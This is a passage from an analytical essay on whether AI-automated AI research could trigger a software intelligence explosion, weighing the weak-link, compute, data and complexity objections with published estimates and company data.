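Tadepalli applies the weak-link model to AI research itself. A company has *L* human researchers, and AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks. Suppose that AI labour is unlimited. The tasks AI can do no longer hold anything up, so all the people move to the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human effort as before. Research capacity still cannot exceed

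$$\overline{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

With 90% of tasks automated and σ = 0, the whole tenfold gain comes from people concentrating on the remaining tenth of the work. At higher values of σ, plentiful AI work also makes up for some of the shortage of human work. (Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves out the gain from moving people, so for the same share it gives a tenth as much, or about 37 at σ = 0.61.)

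Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 also comes from work on the wider economy. Nobody knows whether either value suits an AI company. At 90% automation, the ceiling is 27 if σ is 0.3 and 366 if it is 0.61.

A company with a finite number of chips would stay well below the ceiling. At 90% automation and σ = 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce multiplies research capacity by about 68, and 1,000 times the workforce multiplies it by about 207.

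Even so, a 68-fold increase in research capacity would be enormous. If α stops rising, the loop fizzles, because research effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find. If α keeps rising, so does the ceiling on research capacity, but the loop still fizzles if the ceiling rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The weak-link objection therefore depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks.

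### Efficiency and capability

In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. An intelligence explosion can still happen, whereas in the older literature explosive growth usually requires full automation. For an explosion to occur, the cost of running AI has to fall fast enough, which he calls efficiency, and the human share has to shrink fast enough, which he calls capability.

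Let *A* now stand for the general level of AI technology. The work that AI gets from each chip grows in proportion to *A*^η (eta), and the human-only share of tasks shrinks in proportion to *A*^(−μ) (mu). With λ for duplicated work and β for the difficulty of finding ideas, as before, the conditions are

$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

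The efficiency return, *r*<sub>E</sub>, is the familiar return to research, applied to the cost of running models rather than training them. The capability return, *r*<sub>C</sub>, is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI labour grows only on the tasks AI can already do, and the tasks that still need people slow research down. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks, with less AI labour on each. Total research capacity can never exceed the combined human and AI workforce, so if that workforce grows too slowly, it cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

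### Estimating the automated share

No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a task's difficulty is the time it takes a skilled human, and that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses the human completion times of the 96 tasks in METR's test suite to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and from this he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people.

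If 80% of research hours were in tasks too long for AI, three doublings of AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) would cut that share to about 5%. METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so three doublings would take only 13 months. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion holds fixed. Even with this correction, the capability return is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

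For efficiency, he estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. That gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold and within the range of other estimates of *r*. As with Eth and Davidson's estimate, this figure may be too high because it counts only staff as research input.

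These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only capability was sufficient in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and his model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, leaving out training compute and experiment compute. The loop could be stronger than he estimates, because the model would count an AI that chose research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task.

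The rate of efficiency progress is the largest unknown. Estimates from his four sources range from about 3.2-fold a year down to 1.1-fold. The lowest counts only innovations that help equally at every scale of training. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

The capability return looks safer, and it stays above 1 with a pessimistic value for any one input. It is about 1.35 at σ = 0. It is about 1.4 if each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work, the low end of his range, instead of 60%. It falls below 1, to about 0.5, only with both changes.

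But all these figures assume that long tasks are the ones AI can't do. METR needs tasks that it can score and that professionals can finish in a test, so its suite probably contains fewer very long tasks than real research does. The assumption fails if the hard part of research is a short task. Deciding that an idea isn't worth pursuing may take an experienced researcher ten minutes, and by Tadepalli's method that would count as a task AI could do years ago.

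### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up one part of AI development and leave another untouched, which a single figure for the share of tasks automated would not show. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts partly because progress can accelerate only until the untouched part becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power that one of them needs to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement in the same process brings the total to 50.5 units and efficiency to 1.98 times its original level. No further work on that process can raise it to 2. The loop might have met the condition for self-sustaining acceleration during the first improvement, but it can't during the second unless AI starts to improve the other process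 too.

A component can also reach its own limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, where results are much harder to check.

Anthropic has already met a bottleneck of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude, the company's AI model, generated more code. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI takes over reviewing as well, development may speed up again.

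### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives another reason why AI could make discoveries unaided and still not replace researchers. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height.

Let *m* be the share of apples within the agents' reach. With spending *x*<sub>H</sub> on people and *x*<sub>A</sub> on agents, who find apples at rates *f*<sub>H</sub> and *f*<sub>A</sub>, the share of apples still on the tree is

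$$m\,e^{-f_Hx_H-f_Ax_A}+(1-m)\,e^{-f_Hx_H}$$

Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so if *m* is 0.6 and people have picked nothing, unlimited spending on agents still leaves 40% of the apples. A company should therefore spend on agents first and go back to people once the low apples are nearly gone. From then on, each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the agents. Each taller generation of AI gives a jump in progress but leaves the underlying rate unchanged.

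The apple-picking model contradicts the law of motion, in which doubling the number of AI researchers always increases research effort. In the apple-picking model, an agent might do a week's worth of a professional's work on a problem, but running it again doesn't add a second week's worth, because it has already made the progress it can. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in March 2026 could advance well-studied optimisation problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stopped making progress.

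The loop can still accelerate in an extended version of the model, where the apples that agents pick help to build a taller generation of agents. If the added height brings enough new apples within reach, each generation's improvement is larger than the last. If the apples thin out just above the agents' reach, progress stalls until people pick some of the higher ones. Nobody knows how the remaining improvements to AI are distributed, and Cunningham and Shetty describe this part of their model as only a proof of concept.

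Their evidence that agents choose easy improvements comes partly from a public contest to train a small language model to GPT-2's standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, saved 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. Two of the four records that involved AI saved 1.2% and 0.9%, using standard programming tricks. The comparison is a little unfair because Muon came early, when there was much more time left to save.

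The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got a larger gain by letting an agent work on a similar model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the model himself. He called the improvements real, but not yet novel or ground-breaking research.

### Agents with unpublished research questions

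In both of those examples, the agent has a score to improve, but no such score exists for choosing a hypothesis or deciding what evidence would settle it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from its training data. The papers' original authors graded the results.

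Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate credit for experiments. The authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the original authors' ideas.

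Both agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent even half of its credit.

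More feedback didn't solve the problem. The agents repeatedly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues see some hope in the reviews, because a reviewer that reliably recognises bad research could help to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

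The sample is only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But bias seems unlikely to explain scores this low, especially since the AI reviewer agreed with so many of the criticisms. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

The result counts against Tadepalli's use of time horizons to measure capability. These agents could keep working for days but failed at judgements that take a person very little time, such as whether a test was large enough to rule out an idea. If that is typical, longer time horizons overstate how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking. The best reply is that AI companies may not need much of this judgement. Agents already do well at improving a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how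 much of frontier AI development consists of that and how much depends on open-ended research.

### Measures from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish data on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

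Success rates are a better measure of research than hours of agent work, since an agent can work for hours without making progress. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks, much as the weak-link model predicts.

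In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam used the same data to estimate on Noah Smith's blog that OpenAI's agents could finish tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time. METR's comparable figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of help. A researcher at OpenAI can interrupt an agent because it is stuck or because she has changed her mind, and both would count against the agent. METR's tasks have fixed goals, and nobody watches the agent work. Naam acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

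Tadepalli's capability return depends on how fast the time horizon grows, so a short horizon is not in itself a problem for an intelligence explosion. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes could double as quickly as one that starts at three hours. Slow growth would be a bigger problem, and Naam also reports that July's results were similar to the average for January to July, so the horizon for unaided work had hardly grown. If that continued, the capability return would be close to zero. But seven months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers delegated more complex work as the year went on, which could hide real improvement.

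Anthropic measures the human share more directly. For an index published in September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. They found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but did none autonomously.

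Research may have sped up even though AI cannot yet do it fully autonomously. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, criticises the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Outsiders can do little to check how much acceleration has occurred. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that almost all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

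Anthropic's index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate. If AI has automated all the work Claude leads, which is a generous assumption, then α is 0.26 and research capacity can reach only about 1.4 times human capacity at σ = 0, or 2.2 times at σ = 0.61, however many copies of Claude the company runs. The human share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, and at that rate it would halve every 14 months. Under Tadepalli's method, it halves about every 100 days. Using the slower rate and keeping his other inputs unchanged lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration and lower than his efficiency return.

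Two readings of a company's own index can't establish a trend. The 0.8 figure is too low if automation starts slowly and then speeds up, and too high if much of the work that Claude leads still depends on its human supervisors.

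## The need for computing power and data in AI research

An AI system that could do every research task would still need chips to test its ideas. Nobody can work out from first principles whether a new training method will beat the old one, so AI companies train models with each and compare the results. A company with enough chips for 100 such tests a month could still run only 100 if it added a million AI researchers, even though they would give it far more ideas to test.

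AI companies already use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined as training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates are similar for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Coding agents now use some of these chips too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

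### Labour and compute as separate inputs

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Let *L* be research labour, from people and AI systems together, and *E* experiment compute, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, research effort is

$$R=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+\tfrac{1}{2}E^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

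Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, whereas in the weak-link model it was the elasticity between research tasks. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of *L* and *E*, and when σ is 0, it becomes the smaller of *L* and *E*. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
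|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | unlimited |
| 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, as in the weak-link model, so the loop eventually dies out whatever the return to research, unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed team of humans would have set off an explosion without any AI. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 2, as it did when staff and computing power counted equally. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually comes almost entirely from labour, and the threshold for *r* falls back to 1.

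### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that if compute can easily replace staff, companies should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. σ is then the percentage by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

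The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute is the cost of renting the chips each company probably had at the time.

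They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't by itself bias σ, because the method relies on changes over time, but σ could be badly biased if the true ratio changed.

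The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two are strong substitutes. With equal weights and compute held fixed, 1,000 times the labour would raise research effort about 330-fold.

Whitfill and Wu worried that this baseline leaves out the growing size of frontier models. If researchers can only learn what they need from experiments close to the size of the best current model, experiments have to grow as that model grows. Their second version therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is research compute divided by training compute. More efficient algorithms don't raise this number, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model equally. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative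 value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

The two versions give different results because compute has become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves in a year and the frontier model uses four times as much of it, an experiment the size of the frontier model costs twice as much. Over the period, AI companies spent less on wages relative to compute. In the baseline, this suggests that compute can replace staff, because companies shifted their spending towards compute as it became cheaper. In the second version, it suggests that nothing else can replace experiments, because companies spent more on them even though each one cost more.

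Neither version is very convincing. If the baseline were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The second version sets research compute to a fixed fraction of training compute, so, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, the number of frontier experiments at each company never changes in their data. They are therefore trying to estimate how companies respond to the price of something whose quantity they have assumed to be constant.

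They also repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. The second version always gave a low value, between −0.77 and 0.13. The baseline stayed above 1 with one exception, when a different way of calculating the price of compute brought it down to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold that matters most in their own model. (The margin of error includes 1, so it would be a mistake to read much into it.)

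### Davidson's replies

Before this study, the objection relied on figures from other industries. Epoch AI cited a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a similar value would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

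He thinks manufacturing is a poor guide. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They usually look at the short run, before firms have reorganised to use the extra workers, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while an intelligence explosion would bring smarter and faster workers as well as more of them. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

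Davidson also estimates σ from the maximum speed-up it implies. If σ is 0.7, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's progress only about fivefold. He finds any maximum below tenfold implausible and doubts one below thirtyfold, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early, test better ideas and make all the software run faster. He infers that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1.

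This is an intuition about what very capable researchers could do, and what it implies about σ depends heavily on how much compute matters today. Davidson assumes that labour and compute have equal weight. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8. That is too low to be plausible by his own standard, so σ would have to be higher.

He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, but could well do so later. His argument is more persuasive as a case for fast progress than for accelerating progress. At σ = 0.83, 1,000 times the labour makes research ten times as fast. But by then, 1% more labour raises research effort by only 0.2%, so *r* would have to exceed 5 for progress to keep accelerating, compared with 2 at the start.

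Davidson has a better reply, which would remove the objection altogether. He argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then both double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the loop accelerates if *r* is above 1.

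This works only if experiments on models of a given capability stay informative as the frontier advances. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes they don't. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of a company's compute. Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. For ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen.

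He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, with no additional hardware.

### The call for experiments

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill (2025) examine the case between these extremes, where σ is 1. They estimate how much compute matters from the share of research money that AI companies spend on it, which they put at about two-thirds. Doubling labour alone then yields only a third of a doubling of research effort, so *r* has to exceed 3. All their central estimates of *r* are below 3.

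The spending share is a reasonable guide if companies divide their budgets sensibly, since a company that could get more from an extra dollar spent on salaries than on chips would hire more people. But it describes the present mix of people and chips, so it can't show what would happen if labour became almost free.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from models and historical data, and that the best way forward is to run experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each of them discovers. If those with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute would be less of a bottleneck than it seems. They also want tests of how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and of how much progress comes from better data.

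The randomised experiment still seems not to have been run. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed it among the evidence they would like from AI companies, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggested cheaper alternatives, such as randomising the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even the full experiment could make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it would be in the long run, because researchers given a small compute budget for a few months may not have time to develop new ways of working with it.

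Other researchers have since tried small versions of the other two experiments.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A separate objection concerns the chips needed to train the final model. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. If so, doubling efficiency would be as good as doubling training compute, and AI systems could make up for a fixed stock of chips by improving algorithms.

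Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, swapped its improvements for older methods, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including a complete change in the model's design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

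Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by varying the size of the models. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The Transformer then replaced it and is still the basis of current models. They trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level. If that trend continues up to the compute that developers used in 2023, the Transformer's advantage is 352-fold.

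A second improvement also grows with scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, an inefficiency that grows with the compute available. Correcting it gave a further 3.7-fold improvement at 2023 compute levels. The total improvement from all sources is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a log scale.

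Developers can therefore seem to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything, merely by applying an old invention to larger models. An extreme case makes this clear. Let *C* be capability and *T* training compute, and suppose that

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, raises capability, *C*, only until *A* equals training compute, *T*. If *A* and *T* are both 100, *C* is 10,000. Raising *A* to a million leaves *C* at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If *T* then doubles to 200, *C* quadruples to 40,000. Anyone who assumed that capability was *A* times *T* would attribute one doubling of *C* to compute and the other to better algorithms, even though the algorithms had not improved.

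In this extreme case, a software intelligence explosion stalls as soon as *A* reaches *T*, however high the return to research. AI researchers could keep improving the algorithms, but the next model would be no more capable, and so no better at research.

In practice, algorithmic improvements do help at small scale, though less than at large scale. And in a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed but very large. If someone had invented the Transformer in 2023 instead of 2017, developers would have received the whole 352-fold gain at once, with no growth in compute. New inventions can therefore still bring gains when compute is fixed, although old ones stop bringing further gains. However, Gundlach and colleagues found only two scale-dependent inventions in 11 years. They suggest that future progress may similarly depend on rare design changes, and that AI may help less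 with these because the results are hard to check.

These findings weaken Davidson's argument that algorithmic progress would already have slowed if near-frontier experiments were essential. If much of the measured progress came from growing compute, it would have continued even while a shortage of such experiments was holding research back.

They may also weaken his suggestion that researchers can rely on small experiments. An invention that helps mainly at scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers without much compute might discard it. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from very small models, with no more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their 352-fold figure depends on that method being reliable, and if it is, AI researchers could also use it to find scale-dependent improvements with little compute.

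Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the second of these points about an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Another reason for doubt is that researchers have spent years learning to scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues admit. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, the opposite of what one would expect if compute drove most of the progress. It thinks better data is a more likely explanation for that year's improvement.

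Past data can't settle what would happen if compute were fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the easier question of what past improvements needed from the question that matters, which is whether future improvements will need more compute. AI systems with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for improvements that work at that scale.

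### Progress from better data

Measures of algorithmic progress usually include every improvement that doesn't come from compute, including better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of the total. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, he writes, have almost the same design and training methods as Meta's older Llama 2, but perform far better because their developers used more data and chose it to teach the skills that people want and that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Millidge thinks it probably knows more than Qwen3 about subjects that aren't tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

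If he is right, the loop needs better data as well as better ideas. Millidge notes that AI companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and that two of the largest data suppliers each had revenue of around $1 billion. He came to expect advanced AI somewhat later because of this human effort, since a system that learned well wouldn't need experts to cover every skill in such detail.

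He also admits that he has no detailed evidence and is relying on his experience in the field. As a simple test, he proposes training models with old and new methods on old and new data, using the same amount of compute, to see which change helps more.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. They chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Changing both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, well below the 44 times expected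 from multiplying the separate gains.

The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the experiment misses the main benefit of better recipes, which was to make very large training runs possible without the training breaking down. The experiment also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, whereas many of the gains of the previous two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.

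Gundlach and colleagues reach a very different figure for data, a factor of no more than three, which they call highly uncertain. They measure how well a model predicts text, while Patel and Han measure how well it answers questions, which is where data aimed at particular skills should help most. Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has said that they don't claim to explain improvements in capability more broadly, and don't claim that data must account for the progress left unexplained.

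Even if most progress has come from data, this may not slow the feedback loop. Patel and Han report a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by trial and error, for example by filtering the text in different ways, training a model on each version and keeping the best one. This would need experiment compute, so the objection about data would partly become the objection about chips. The gains would also eventually run out, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can only improve the data so much.

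AI systems can also write new training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. A large model can also produce data for a smaller one. Epoch AI describes a case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But the larger model has to exist first, so this is better evidence for catching up with little compute than for advancing the frontier. Generating data also takes compute, around 20% of AI companies' total by some guesses, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

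Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that a shortage of data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion. Much of what AI researchers know comes from experience that nobody has written down, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster or which research direction to choose, and some of the necessary data depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks, an AI company would first need months of recordings, and its first attempt to learn from them would fail.

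Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, sees a similar problem in his work. Building tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking models, and only a limited number are available to hire. He says that trying to expand too quickly produces "slop".

Davidson answers that AI will learn to need less data. Humans learn from a tiny fraction of the data that current AI requires, and a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so he expects automated researchers to find a learning method that is similarly efficient and works across many fields. The teenager shows that such learning is possible, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. The example also doesn't show that the method would be easy to find, and Reed thinks automated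 researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms.

Reed's months of recording would slow the loop by adding a delay to each round of improvement. These delays would make the loop fizzle only if each generation of AI needed more human data than the last. That seems least likely in programming and algorithm design, the skills that matter most for improving AI, because AI systems can produce and check much of their own data there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider the possibility of a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in work whose results are harder to check.

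## Computationally hard problems and the value of more copies

Even with all the chips and data they could use, AI researchers might face problems so hard that huge increases in computing power barely help. This objection draws on computational complexity theory, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no answers meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. If a computer solves it by trying every combination, each extra variable doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, and one a million times as fast only about twenty more. If designing better AI is like this, even vast efficiency gains from the self-improvement loop could lead to very little further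 progress.

Ramez Naam gave a milder version, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, which is only 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern Branwen quotes this passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and objects that the AI could copy itself to get a mind 100% as intelligent. Branwen is right, but copying only prevents a decline in intelligence. Each further gain could still take more work than the last, which is what β measures in the law of motion.

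### Felten's argument from chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten based his version on chess, in a 2018 post for the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Over more than 30 years, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. If *I* is intelligence, this gives

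$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\log I$$

and after a long time *T*, intelligence has grown roughly as *T* log *T*. With *k* set to 1, going from *T* = 1,000 to *T* = 2,000 multiplies intelligence by about 2.2, when purely linear growth would have multiplied it by 2. In the law of motion, growth this close to linear means that β exceeds λ by about 1. If λ is 1, the return to research is therefore about 0.5, less than half the central estimates for AI software.

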